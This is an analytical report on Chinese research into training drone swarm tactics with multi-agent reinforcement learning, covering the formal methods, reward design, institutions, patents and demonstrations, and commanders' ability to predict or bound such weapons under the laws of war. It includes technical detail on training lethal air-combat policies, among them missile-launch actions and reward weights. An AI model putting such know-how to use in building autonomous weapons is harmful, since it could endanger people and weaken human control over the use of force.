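# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for swarm tactics in Chinese defense research

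## What is a learned swarm tactic, and what does a commander need to know about it?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another in flight, without a separate pilot for each. Its tactics can be scripted or learned through training. For a scripted swarm, programmers write the rules, and anyone with the code can, given time, work out what a drone will do when an enemy closes in. For a trained swarm, engineers run many simulated battles while a program adjusts the weights, which are numbers inside a neural network, so that the drones win more often. The resulting tactics are stored in the weights rather than written by a person.

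Chinese universities, defense institutes and aircraft designers pursue such training through multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which software learns by trial and error, guided by a score, where several decision-makers affect one another. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Based Game*, a Chinese survey of the field by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists cooperative combat by several aircraft among MARL's uses, along with self-driving cars and teams of robots. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls the kind of war in which this would matter "intelligentized" warfare. PLA theorists use the term for the stage after mechanized and informatized war, when artificial intelligence is used throughout weapons, command and logistics, and faster, better decisions matter more than bigger platforms. They often cite uncrewed swarms as an example.

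### Rules and weights

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes how programmers traditionally produce a simulated fighter pilot. They interview experts, turn the answers into a conceptual model, and write it as a decision tree or something similar. A rule in such a script can be as simple as "IF enemy in pursuit AND close, perform jink" (a sharp evasive turn). This process is slow, and some of the experts' knowledge is lost between the interview and the code. But a reviewer can dispute the rule, change what counts as "close", and know which behavior has changed.

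A neural network is much harder to review. It takes in numbers describing the situation, multiplies and adds them through several layers, and outputs an action. Any reason for the action is implicit, as Gorton and colleagues put it. A single weight usually has no tactical meaning that a reviewer could dispute.

The contrast between learned and scripted swarms is less sharp in real systems. A trained network often runs on top of hand-written flight control. And when fifty drones follow simple, readable rules at once, they can produce patterns that surprise the people who wrote the rules. Still, reviewers of a scripted swarm can go back and read its rules.

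### Two drones chase a third

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a game in which any number of drones carrying nets try to catch another drone. Every drone starts at a random point in a walled arena, and the pursuers succeed when the evader's center comes close enough to any of their nets.

Each drone is an agent. Its observation is what it senses at a given moment, and its action is what it does next. The policy is the trained function that turns observations into actions. After every step, a formula written by the designers gives what just happened a numerical score, called the reward. An episode is one chase, from the random start to a capture or a time-out. Training means running many episodes and adjusting the policy's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

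Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) defined these terms for one pursuer and one evader in *AgilePE*, a project of Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities. They ran 2,048 simulated arenas in parallel, each measuring 6 by 6 by 3 meters. A drone observes its own position, attitude, speed and recent commands, plus the opponent's recent movements, which the simulator hides whenever the opponent leaves the drone's cone of view. Its action is four numbers, one for thrust and three for rates of rotation, updated 60 times a second. The pursuer's reward increases as it gets closer to the evader, but only while the evader is in view, and the evader's reward is the reverse. Both lose points for speeding, for nearing the walls or each other, and for jerky commands.

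That formula doesn't describe how to chase or escape. But when the trained evader faced a pursuer scripted to head straight for its target, it dashed behind the pursuer, slowed until the pursuer began to turn, and then circled to stay just outside its view. This is a learned tactic, a recurring pattern of action that training produced and no programmer wrote. The reward formula already rewarded the evader for staying out of sight, so the timing is more surprising than the aim. Tang and colleagues also saw the dash when real quadrotors flew using the simulation-trained network without further training. Those flights were one against one, without obstacles, in an arena where a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, and a swarm over a battlefield would have none of these advantages.

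Training can also produce tactics the designers don't want. In the net-carrying experiments, the pursuers tended to keep away from the walls, and the evader quickly learned to fly along them. The researchers responded by marking off a strip beside each wall and penalizing only the evader for entering it. Designers give a trained drone most of its instructions this way, by changing the rewards or penalties for a behavior and letting training find another.

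### The same game in symbols

Researchers usually write a team of partly informed agents as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In one line it is

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ⟩

where I is the set of agents, S the possible states of the world, Aᵢ the actions open to agent i, T the probability of moving from one state to another given everybody's actions, R the reward, Ωᵢ the observations agent i can receive, O the probability of each observation, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. A joint policy π gives every agent its own policy. Training looks for the π with the highest expected discounted reward:

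J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜ is the actions of the whole team. The discount γ makes early success worth more than late success. If γ is 0.99, a capture 100 steps from now counts for about 37 percent of a capture now. At 60 steps per second, 100 steps take less than two seconds.

Most of the difficulty comes from partial observability. A drone never sees the full state, so a good policy generally has to depend on the history of what the drone has observed, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with each step. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives a formula for counting the possible policies. For two drones, two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, a game far simpler than any air battle, the number of joint policies has 616 digits. That is too many to search exhaustively,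 so training tries only a sample. The resulting policy did well in the training episodes, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best one, and a second run might not find the same one.

The Dec-POMDP also describes only one side, a team with a shared reward. It can treat an enemy whose behavior is fixed as part of the environment, like wind, but if the enemy also learns, the problem becomes a game between the two sides' policies.

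### Learning against a moving target

Even within one team, learning together is unstable. If the second pursuer always flew the same way, the first could learn the best reply to it. But the second is learning too, so what the first has learned may no longer be right. Researchers call this non-stationarity, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Amato points out another problem that remains even when each agent has learned correct values for its own actions. If the pursuers succeed whenever one goes left and the other right, each drone rates the two directions equally, and both may go left.

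The common remedy is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, which takes place in a simulator, the learning program can use all available information, including the true position of every aircraft and the other agents' policies. In flight, each drone acts only on what it observes itself. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026), from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses this method. During training, a separate network called the critic receives the state of the whole simulated battle and estimates how well it is going. The aircraft all share one policy, which takes nineteen numbers as input: eight about the aircraft itself, six about the nearest enemy and five about the nearest incoming missile. None of these numbers describes a teammate. Any cooperation between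 the aircraft comes from having trained together, and they carry no team plan that a commander could inspect.

Hand-written enemies are limited as training opponents, because a team trained against one script learns to beat that particular script. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. The opponent therefore improves along with the agent. But strategies may not rank neatly from worst to best. The survey uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate games in which strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In such a game, an agent can cycle through the same strategies, each time forgetting what it learned in the previous cycle.

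Tang and colleagues measured something like this when they tested a pursuer trained by plain self-play against a scripted evader. The pursuer had the evader in view 49 percent of the time after 1,000 training steps, 28 percent after 3,000, 58 percent after 15,000 and 42 percent after 30,000. Against its own training partner, it ended up above 90 percent, because that evader had stopped finding any defense. Such a high score mostly reflects a weak opponent, though it can look like mastery.

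Training against an opponent pool, a stored set of earlier enemy policies, helped a good deal. A pursuer trained mainly against the more difficult members of its pool kept every stored evader in view more than 82 percent of the time, and the scripted evader 88 percent of the time. However, the trained agents became somewhat more vulnerable to simple scripted behavior. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which opponents it was measured against.

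### Predicting, understanding, bounding

A person who orders a strike with an ordinary guided missile picks the target, but an autonomous weapon selects its target later, without that person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the laws of war and wants a new treaty on such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it therefore argues that commanders must judge at the moment of activation whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC's definition covers drones that select and attack targets but not those that merely fly themselves, and in the simulation by Li and colleagues, "launch missile" is one of the ten actions the network can choose.

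The usual terms for what a commander must know to make such a judgment have no settled meaning. *Mystery Machines* (2020), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), identifies significant ambiguity in what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for an intelligent system. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a policy paper on military AI, places both under "transparency", together with explainability, interpretability and reliability. It helps to distinguish three abilities. Predicting a swarm means saying in advance what it will do, or what effects it will have, in stated conditions. Understanding it means saying why it acts as it does. Bounding it means limiting where, when, against what or how it may act.

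A commander may be able to predict a swarm's individual moves, know the limits on its behavior, or predict the result of using it, and can do any one of these without the others. For example, a strong chess engine's human opponent cannot predict its individual moves, because anyone who could do so unaided would play as well as the engine. But the opponent knows it will make only legal moves, on sixty-four squares, within a time limit, and can predict that it will win. Running an identical copy of the engine may reveal its next move, and engineers can likewise rerun a frozen swarm policy in a simulator. However, the rerun is only as accurate as its inputs, and in battle many of those come from an enemy whose decisions the engineers cannot rerun in the same way.

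A landmine is the reverse case. A recruit can learn in a minute how pressure sets off the fuze, and the mine stays where it is laid, but the soldier who lays it cannot predict who will step on it. The ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and blames unacceptable humanitarian harm on how loosely armies have used them. A fence or a self-neutralizing fuze puts a bound on the mine's effects but does not make it easier to predict who will set it off.

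The mine example also shows the difference between predicting a weapon's maneuvers and predicting its effects. Two net-carrying drones in a sealed hall with one target may go left or right, and nobody needs to know which. If tests under the same conditions have gone well, an observer can still say with some confidence that the drones will net the target and nothing else, because nothing else is in the hall. Predicting effects matters more to a commander, because the law concerns who and what gets hit, and a swarm whose every turn the enemy could foresee would be a poor weapon.

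The ICRC doubts that the distinction resolves the problem for complex swarms. It argues that when group behavior emerges from many interacting drones, performance can be predicted only as a probability tied to expected surroundings, and a commander could hardly anticipate the effects well enough to direct or limit them. It concludes that such weapons, when they rely on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. This argument depends on inferring uncertain effects from uncertain behavior. The inference is weak in the sealed hall, where the walls limit the effects however the drones behave. It is much stronger if someone launches the same two drones, with the same weights, over a town where other people are also flying drones.

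## Who in China does this research, and how close is it to use?

Most of the public evidence on learned swarm tactics in China comes from simulation. Universities with defense ties, the PLA's own universities and state companies all work on drone swarms, and several of them publish on reinforcement learning. State television has shown large swarms in flight, but neither the footage nor the reports about it establish that any of those swarms used learned tactics. There is also no public evidence that a regular PLA unit operates a swarm that uses them.

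Some kinds of evidence are much better indicators of military use than others. A published paper shows that a method worked under conditions the researchers chose. A patent filing adds a claim to own the method, and a tender shows what the military wants to buy. A public demonstration involves real aircraft, but its organizers choose the targets and camera angles. The best evidence would be a regular unit training with the system.

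### The institutions

Seven Chinese universities with close military ties are known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense". Curry (2026) reports in *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* that The Wall Street Journal links them to the recent surge in Chinese military patents. In May 2026, researchers at one of the seven, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, presented a swarm algorithm meant to keep drones hunting after an enemy has jammed their radios and blinded their cameras. They reported a 100 percent kill rate in simulation, but DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, is very skeptical of that figure. A perfect score often means the test was too easy to show where a method fails. Beihang University in Beijing, another of the seven, has published on swarm combat for years, mostly using tactics that its researchers wrote by hand.

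The PLA's own universities also publish openly. In December 2025, a team that included researchers from the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an published *Scalable Pursuit–Evasion Game for Multi-Fixed-Wing UAV*, which studies chases between fixed-wing drones. It uses hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits decisions into higher and lower levels. One author is affiliated with the civilian Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and another with "93420 Forces" in Shijiazhuang, a name that matches the five-digit cover numbers PLA units use. This is an unusually direct link between the research and the forces, but it only shows where the author works, and the unit may never have flown the algorithm.

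The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha is also part of the PLA. Its researchers don't always rely on learning. In *A Swarm Confrontation Method Based on Lanchester Law and Nash Equilibrium* (2022), they divided forces between swarms using game theory and Lanchester's equations, a century-old model of how fast two sides wear each other down.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a civilian institute, produced the 2026 air combat study by Li, Liu and Gao, in which all the aircraft share one trained policy. Researchers at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre in Sichuan simulated a fight between one drone and one jet. They wrote that their algorithm "can be extended" to several AI agents, the South China Morning Post reported. This is best read as a plan, because a method that works for one learning agent may not work for ten.

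In the record, state companies mostly build systems rather than publish research. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) does share a paper with Beihang and Xidian University, *Coordinated target defense for multi-UAVs* (Duan, Tong and Liu). It uses pigeon-inspired optimization, a search procedure partly modeled on homing pigeons. A subsidiary of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation makes Hongshan, a system for managing many uncrewed vehicles at once, and used it to demonstrate coordinated swarm flights at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow. An upgraded version, due at the airshow that opens on December 7, 2026, connects different types of vehicle and uses AI algorithms to carry out several tasks, according to *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026). "AI algorithms" could mean a trained policy, a hand-written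 planner or both.

### The simulators

A policy can learn only from what its simulator models. The most detailed recent account of the available simulators comes from Haocheng Sun of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, a civilian university, and Mulai Tan of the Air Force Engineering University, a military one.

*BVR Sim* (2026) compares its own simulator with three others that anyone can download. BVR stands for "beyond visual range", meaning air combat fought with radar and long-range missiles. Three of the four simulators use JSBSim, an open-source library that calculates how a particular aircraft responds to its controls.

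| Simulator | Flight model | Combat | What the policy decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVR Gym | JSBSim | Beyond visual range | Heading, altitude and throttle; missiles fire automatically |
| LAG | JSBSim | Mainly within visual range | Heading, altitude and speed, plus firing in missile tasks |
| B-ACE | Its own, in the Godot game engine | Beyond visual range | Heading, altitude, how hard to turn, and firing |
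| BVR Sim | JSBSim, with several aircraft types in one battle | Beyond visual range | Changes in heading, altitude and speed, and firing |

In BVR Sim's standard setup, the policy learns how to maneuver and when to fire, while ordinary code picks the target and the weapon. Target choice, the most important of these decisions legally, therefore follows rules that a person can read, unless researchers switch to the simulator's lower-level commands.

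The main attraction of such tools is speed. On one desktop processor, Sun and Tan simulated 104 seconds of a one-against-one fight per real second, so a day of computing produces more than three months of simulated flying. With ten aircraft on each side, the rate fell to about 22 simulated seconds per real second and varied a lot between runs.

A realistic simulator is harder to get. BVR Sim's aircraft include the American F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22, and its missiles include versions of the American AIM-120. When Sun and Tan changed only the way a simulated missile steers, its flight time to a target 16 nautical miles away fell from 36 seconds to 28. A policy that had learned when to shoot and turn away with the slower missile would have the timing wrong with the faster one. Sun and Tan call the comparison a sanity check, not a validation of a real weapon. They also trained a policy on the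 F-16 alone and then tested it, still in simulation, on four other aircraft, with flight controls adapted to each. It won 45.5 percent of its fights on average.

For real use, the PLA would need accurate data on its own drones and missiles, which it has good reason to keep secret. Outsiders already can't use at least one simulator, WUKONG, because its developers haven't released it as an open research tool. Researchers used it to generate tactics for combat beyond visual range.

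### Hawks and doves

The best-known Chinese swarm experiment probably involved no learning. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers had trained defending drones to single out the most vulnerable enemy aircraft, as hawks choose their prey, while the attackers evaded them like doves (pigeons in some accounts). In a test of five against five, the defenders destroyed all five attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent in April 2024, and Duan Haibin, a professor at Beihang, led the modeling, according to Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, which relays much of the Journal's article.

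Duan's published work on the same birds suggests hand-written tactics rather than machine learning, despite the word "trained". In *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), Ruan, Sun and colleagues, including Duan, wrote the defenders' attack and pursuit tactics themselves, based on how hawks hunt. For the attackers, they wrote equations based on how flocks of pigeons fly home. They also analyzed the zone of victory from the time an interception takes, and drew it with isochrones, lines that join points of equal time. A commander could use such a map, which a trained network doesn't come with, to predict where the defense will hold, provided that both sides fly roughly as the equations assume.

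An earlier Beihang University patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), lists Duan as the first inventor. It describes a red drone swarm defending a base against a blue one. The method fills in a payoff matrix, a table of the results for each pairing of a red option with a blue option. It then solves for a mixed strategy, the probability with which each side should choose each option. The inventors ran their example in MATLAB, a program for mathematical computing, on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory.

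Other papers from the university follow the same approach. *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making* (2022), by He, Huo and colleagues, again including Duan, uses a predator-and-prey model with a formula that assigns drones attacking and defending roles. In *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method*, Beihang researchers treated the fight as a differential game, in which both sides steer continuously. They proved that their measure of each position's value satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, the standard condition for best play by both sides.

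The April 2024 patent very likely belongs to this line of work, because it involves the same birds, professor and period. If so, people wrote the hawks' tactics by hand. The test was probably also a simulation, because accounts of it mention no aircraft type, test site or flight, and the example in the 2021 patent ran entirely on a computer. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the main challenge is making such algorithms work on real drones in realistic combat.

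Rules based on animal behavior can also be combined with learning. The Chinese review *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* covers methods in which people write the rules and reinforcement learning tunes their parameters, as well as methods in which MARL generates the rules. When training only tunes the parameters, a reviewer can still read the rule but can't see why a parameter has a particular value. The label "hawk-inspired" alone therefore doesn't show whether a tactic is learned.

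### Patents and tenders

Chinese defense contractors, military institutes and military-linked universities have published at least 930 patent filings on swarm intelligence since the start of 2022, compared with about 60 in the United States, by the Journal's count. The Journal found that at least 10 of the U.S. filings came from Chinese organizations, though BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* attributes all 60 to American engineers.

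The gap is large enough to show where Chinese institutions put their effort, but it is a poor measure of work on learned tactics, because "swarm intelligence" also covers hand-written rules like Duan's and search algorithms modeled on the behavior of ants or whales. Some filings describe learned combat tactics. *Collaborative maneuvering decision-making method in multi-unmanned plane air combat game countermeasure* combines deep reinforcement learning with a model that predicts what the enemy will do. Li, Gao and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to a whole swarm in *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster intelligent confrontation strategy generation method*. However, patent examiners judge whether an invention is new and do not test it in flight against an opponent.

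Tenders and contract awards should be better evidence, since someone intends to pay. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied 2,857 award notices for AI-related defense contracts from 2023 and 2024, according to its page on the Journal's article, *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026). The military plans that CSET gave the Journal are strange. Brane Space's *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article, lists deepfake videos for lasers to project onto buildings and a ground vehicle that would rupture eardrums with 400 decibels of sound. An ordinary sound wave in air cannot go much above 190 decibels, so either someone garbled the figure or the planners wanted something impossible. CSET's Sam Bresnick described the idea behind such plans as "can some company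 deliver this kind of thing". Neither example concerns swarm tactics or shows that the PLA is buying trained policies.

### One soldier and 200 drones

On January 20, 2026, state broadcaster CCTV released details of a swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), according to the Asia Society (2026). CCTV claimed that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. 3DTested reports that the launch truck holds 48 fixed-wing drones, so a swarm of that size would need at least five trucks. According to OODA Loop's *1 soldier, 200 drones*, CCTV credited "autonomous algorithms" with keeping the drones in formation and dividing up reconnaissance and strike tasks.

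Nobody can steer 200 aircraft by hand, so the claim implies that the soldier sets tasks and software does the rest. That software need not use machine learning, since engineers can program formation flight and task division with ordinary rules, for example by letting each drone bid for the target it can reach soonest. NUDT's Xiang Xiaojia told CCTV that each drone carries "an intelligent algorithm", which could describe either kind of software. Xiang also co-wrote a Chinese survey of how well multi-agent deep reinforcement learning scales and transfers, so the university has the expertise.

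On March 25, CCTV showed a second system, Atlas, from launch to strike. It consists of the Swarm-2 launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. One operator can control 96 drones, according to EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026). In the demonstration, the drones had to find and hit a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets. They may well have used a trained network to tell the targets apart, but the targets didn't fight back, so the demonstration didn't test whether the drones could outmaneuver an enemy.

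In September 2026 CETC's research institute wrote that swarms of identical drones can recover on their own from combat losses, communication disruptions and electromagnetic interference, but that the resilience of mixed swarms is an ongoing challenge (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). The Journal, by contrast, describes current swarms as almost entirely dependent on radio links that an enemy can easily disrupt. The staged demonstrations don't establish how much jamming a swarm can withstand. If a swarm can keep operating without its links, it is also harder to stop, because a commander can't recall it.

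In the same article, CETC was more cautious about tactics. It wrote that China had fully mastered formation changes, path planning and task allocation for large fixed-wing swarms, but that tactical innovation against an adversary was "still being explored". This is better evidence than the footage, since a company that sells swarms has little to gain from understating them. It isn't conclusive, because CETC also depends on research contracts and so has a reason to call some problems unsolved. CETC also credits reinforcement learning with moving swarms beyond fixed programming, so its products may already contain some learned components.

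There is even less evidence from regular units. The PLA has added simulated uncrewed wingmen to fighter-pilot training, according to International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026). Pilots are evidently preparing to fly alongside drones, but scripted wingmen would work as well for this as ones trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers have also flown an AI-controlled drone against a human-controlled one, according to ForkLog's *AI pilot beats human in aerial dogfight in 90 seconds*, but that was a duel between two aircraft, not a test of a swarm.

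### Secrecy and hype

Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, noted that outsiders have difficulty judging how sophisticated Chinese weapons are when their makers call them "autonomous" or "intelligentized". Many of these weapons built on existing strengths in drones and missiles, and a missile maker can adopt the newer label without changing the missile much.

Chinese researchers and companies have good reasons to exaggerate their results. A group of Chinese military theorists wrote in October 2024 that swarm operations would become the primary mode of fighting, and a university or company that works on a favored subject can expect attention and money. Researchers can also choose the opponent, the simulator and the measure of success, and a perfect kill rate attracts more publicity than a list of failures. CETC itself complains of overlapping projects and too much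 focus on hype. Foreign coverage adds to the exaggeration by describing "apex predator" drones, though the hawks probably existed only as equations.

The PLA could have secretly flown swarms trained by reinforcement learning on a closed range, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that it hasn't. A secret program would probably differ from the published work mainly in its data: measured performance of Chinese aircraft and missiles, recordings from real sensors, and results of failed flights. Its training methods could be much the same, since Chinese researchers, including some at PLA universities, already publish theirs.

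## How does a team of simulated aircraft learn to fight?

The Institute of Automation's air combat study, from May 2026, shows the whole process on a small scale. Li and colleagues trained two uncrewed combat aircraft to fight two others beyond visual range, entirely in simulation. Their method, ACE-MAPPO, builds on multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO), a standard way of training a team. "ACE" refers to what they added, an "adversarial curriculum" of increasingly difficult opponents and an evolutionary search that tries random variations of the policy.

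The battlefield is a box 200 km long from north to south and 100 km wide. The Blue team starts near the southern edge and the Red team near the northern one. Each aircraft carries four air-to-air missiles and starts at an altitude of 3 km and a speed of 180 meters per second. If the teams flew straight at each other at that speed, they would meet after about nine minutes. The simulator removes an aircraft when a missile hits it or when it touches the edge of the box. A team wins by eliminating both opponents. If neither team has done so after 15 minutes, the team with more survivors wins, and the match is a draw if the numbers are equal.

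### Nineteen numbers in, one command out

The policy takes nineteen inputs. Eight describe the aircraft itself: its three coordinates, speed, pitch, roll, yaw and number of missiles left. Six describe the nearest enemy: its distance, bearing, relative speed, relative altitude, closing speed and the direction it is pointing. The other five cover the nearest incoming missile: whether there is one, and its distance, bearing, approach speed and relative altitude.

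The policy receives no information about the second enemy until that enemy becomes the nearest. It receives none about the teammate at any point, so an aircraft can't tell whether its teammate has already fired at the same target. It also can't track its own missile, because the policy's output depends only on the current nineteen numbers, and the only direct sign of a shot in them is that the missile count has dropped by one.

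Li and colleagues describe no radar error that would make these numbers wrong. Such simplifications are common, according to Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, partly because the performance of military radars is usually classified. (Lahire works for Dassault Aviation, the French fighter manufacturer.)

The policy then chooses one of ten commands:

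- fly straight
- turn left, or turn right, by 30 or 60 degrees
- climb, or dive
- speed up, or slow down
- weave from side to side
- "notch", which means flying at right angles to an enemy radar so that it has trouble telling the aircraft from the ground
- launch a missile

Ordinary flight-control software carries out the command, so the researchers defined the notch, and training only teaches the policy when to use it. The two drones in the Tsinghua and Zhejiang chase experiment, by contrast, had to learn thrust and rotation directly.

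Simulated aircraft have much less to learn when they choose from ten ready-made commands than when they must learn to fly as well as fight, which can take a lot of computing time. Pierron and Lahire report that a Lockheed Martin team, preparing for an American dogfighting contest between AI pilots, spent nearly a month training its low-level maneuvering policies on a machine with 64 processors. The policy that chose among those maneuvers took up to a week to train.

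The ten commands also limit the tactics that training can produce, since every tactic must be a sequence of them. An observer can list everything an aircraft might do next, but the list does not show which it will do. None of the commands is for selecting a target, asking a human for permission or returning to base.

### The critic

The two Blue aircraft share a policy, so each battle provides two aircraft's worth of experience for training one set of weights. At first, the aircraft choose their actions almost at random. To improve the policy, the training program must identify which actions helped. This is hard when a victory comes minutes after the turn that made it possible.

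The critic, which sees the whole battle, helps by estimating how much reward is still to come. The program compares its estimates before and after each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate at step t, rₜ is the reward for that step and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic's estimate is 100 for the current position, Blue notches, and the estimate for the next position is 110. With γ at 0.99 and a step reward of 0.1, δ is 0.1 + 108.9 − 100 = 9. The positive δ means the notch went better than the critic estimated, so training should make it more likely in similar situations. The program adds up the δ values from step t onward, giving less weight to later ones, to get the advantage, Âₜ.

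The benefit of the critic's wider view depends on the game. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) compared MAPPO with a version whose critic sees only what one agent sees. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the two versions scored about the same with two players, 23.9 and 24.0 out of 25. With five players, MAPPO scored 23.0 and the other version scored 20.8. In small battles from the video game StarCraft II, the two versions did about equally well on most maps.

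Pierron and Lahire rank MAPPO among the most reliable and widely used methods for training teams. The games in the original study by Yu and colleagues were all cooperative, and any enemies in them followed a script. The study left competitive games for future work. In air combat the enemy may be learning too, so MAPPO's results in the original games don't establish that it works well there.

### The clipped update

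Simulating battles takes time, so the program updates its policy several times from each batch of battles. But after a few updates, the policy behaves differently from the one that fought those battles. The old battles are then a poor guide to improving it, and further updates can ruin a policy that was working.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by limiting how much the program can gain from any one change. MAPPO uses the same formula for a team. The program adjusts the weights to maximize

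L = E[ min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ]

where ρₜ is the probability that the new policy gives to the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy notched 10 percent of the time in some situation. If the notch went better than expected, the formula rewards raising that probability, but only up to 12 percent. If it went worse than expected, the formula rewards lowering the probability, but only down to 8 percent. The minimum in the formula keeps these limits from applying to changes in the wrong direction. If a good notch has become less likely, the formula penalizes the full decrease, and training pushes the probability back up.

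Clipping keeps a few lucky or unlucky battles from drastically changing the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative average was due to one task, on which training without clipping produced a policy far worse than the random one.

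Another reason for a team to change slowly is that its members are all learning at once. Yu and colleagues suggest that smaller updates reduce the resulting instability. In their StarCraft battles, looser clipping, which allows larger updates, often led to worse policies.

Clipping applies only during training, when it removes the incentive for larger changes to the policy. It doesn't restrict what the aircraft may do. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping neither strictly limits how far the policy can change nor guarantees safety. The policy can still change further because the same weights also move in response to other samples.

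ACE-MAPPO also changes the policy in a way that bypasses clipping. Every 20 episodes, the program makes five copies of the policy with random changes to their weights. The copies and the current policy each fight ten battles. If the best copy scores high enough, the program moves the main policy's weights part of the way toward it. This helps when training is stuck on a mediocre tactic that small adjustments can't improve. But ten battles are a small sample, so some of these moves are probably toward copies that were just lucky. In a fight without draws, a copy exactly as good as its opponent would win at least seven of ten battles about one time in six.

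### What earns reward

Li and colleagues give each aircraft a reward made of three terms:

reward = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × position + 0.3 × threat

The result term is 1,000 for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat, and the team receives it only at the end of the fight. A policy that starts almost at random rarely gets useful information from that alone, so the other two terms provide feedback at every step.

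The position term rewards an aircraft for pointing its nose at the enemy and being close to it:

position = (1 − θ/180°) × e^(−d/D)

where θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the enemy, d is the distance to the enemy, and D is a reference distance for this kind of combat. The threat term is zero unless a missile is approaching. If one is, the term is −e^(−m/S), where m is the missile's distance and S is a safety distance.

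If the enemy is at the reference distance and 45 degrees off the nose, the angle factor is 1 − 45/180 = 0.75 and the distance factor is e⁻¹ = 0.368. After weighting, the position term adds 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.368 = 0.110. A missile exactly at the safety distance subtracts 0.3 × 0.368 = 0.110, so the two cancel. The table shows what happens when the aircraft turns while the enemy stays at the reference distance.

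| Nose | Incoming missile | Position | Threat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° off the enemy | At the safety distance | +0.110 | −0.110 | 0 |
| Straight at the enemy | At the safety distance | +0.147 | −0.110 | +0.037 |
| Directly away | At the safety distance | 0 | −0.110 | −0.110 |
| Directly away | At twice the safety distance | 0 | −0.041 | −0.041 |

Turning away from the missile lowers the reward at first, because the aircraft gives up its position and the missile is still just as close. Running raises the reward only later, if the missile falls behind or the aircraft survives to win. When the aircraft runs depends on the critic's estimates of future reward, not on a rule in the reward formula, so a person can't work out from the formula alone at what distance a trained aircraft will turn.

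A reward's influence also depends on its size, not just its weight. Victory has a weight of only 0.3 but earns 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, while position can never earn more than 0.4 in one step. Discounting reduces the value of a distant victory. With a discount factor of 0.99, a victory 500 steps in the future is worth about 2 now, whereas earning 0.11 for position at every step until then is worth about 11. The aircraft may therefore mostly seek position early in a battle and victory near its end. Li and colleagues chose the weights empirically, not from any doctrine about how much risk an aircraft should take, and kept them fixed in every experiment.

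The reward has no separate term for some things a commander would care about. A team that wins with one surviving aircraft receives the same 1,000 as a team that loses none, and firing all four missiles carries no larger penalty than firing one. A different designer might well have penalized both lost aircraft and missile use.

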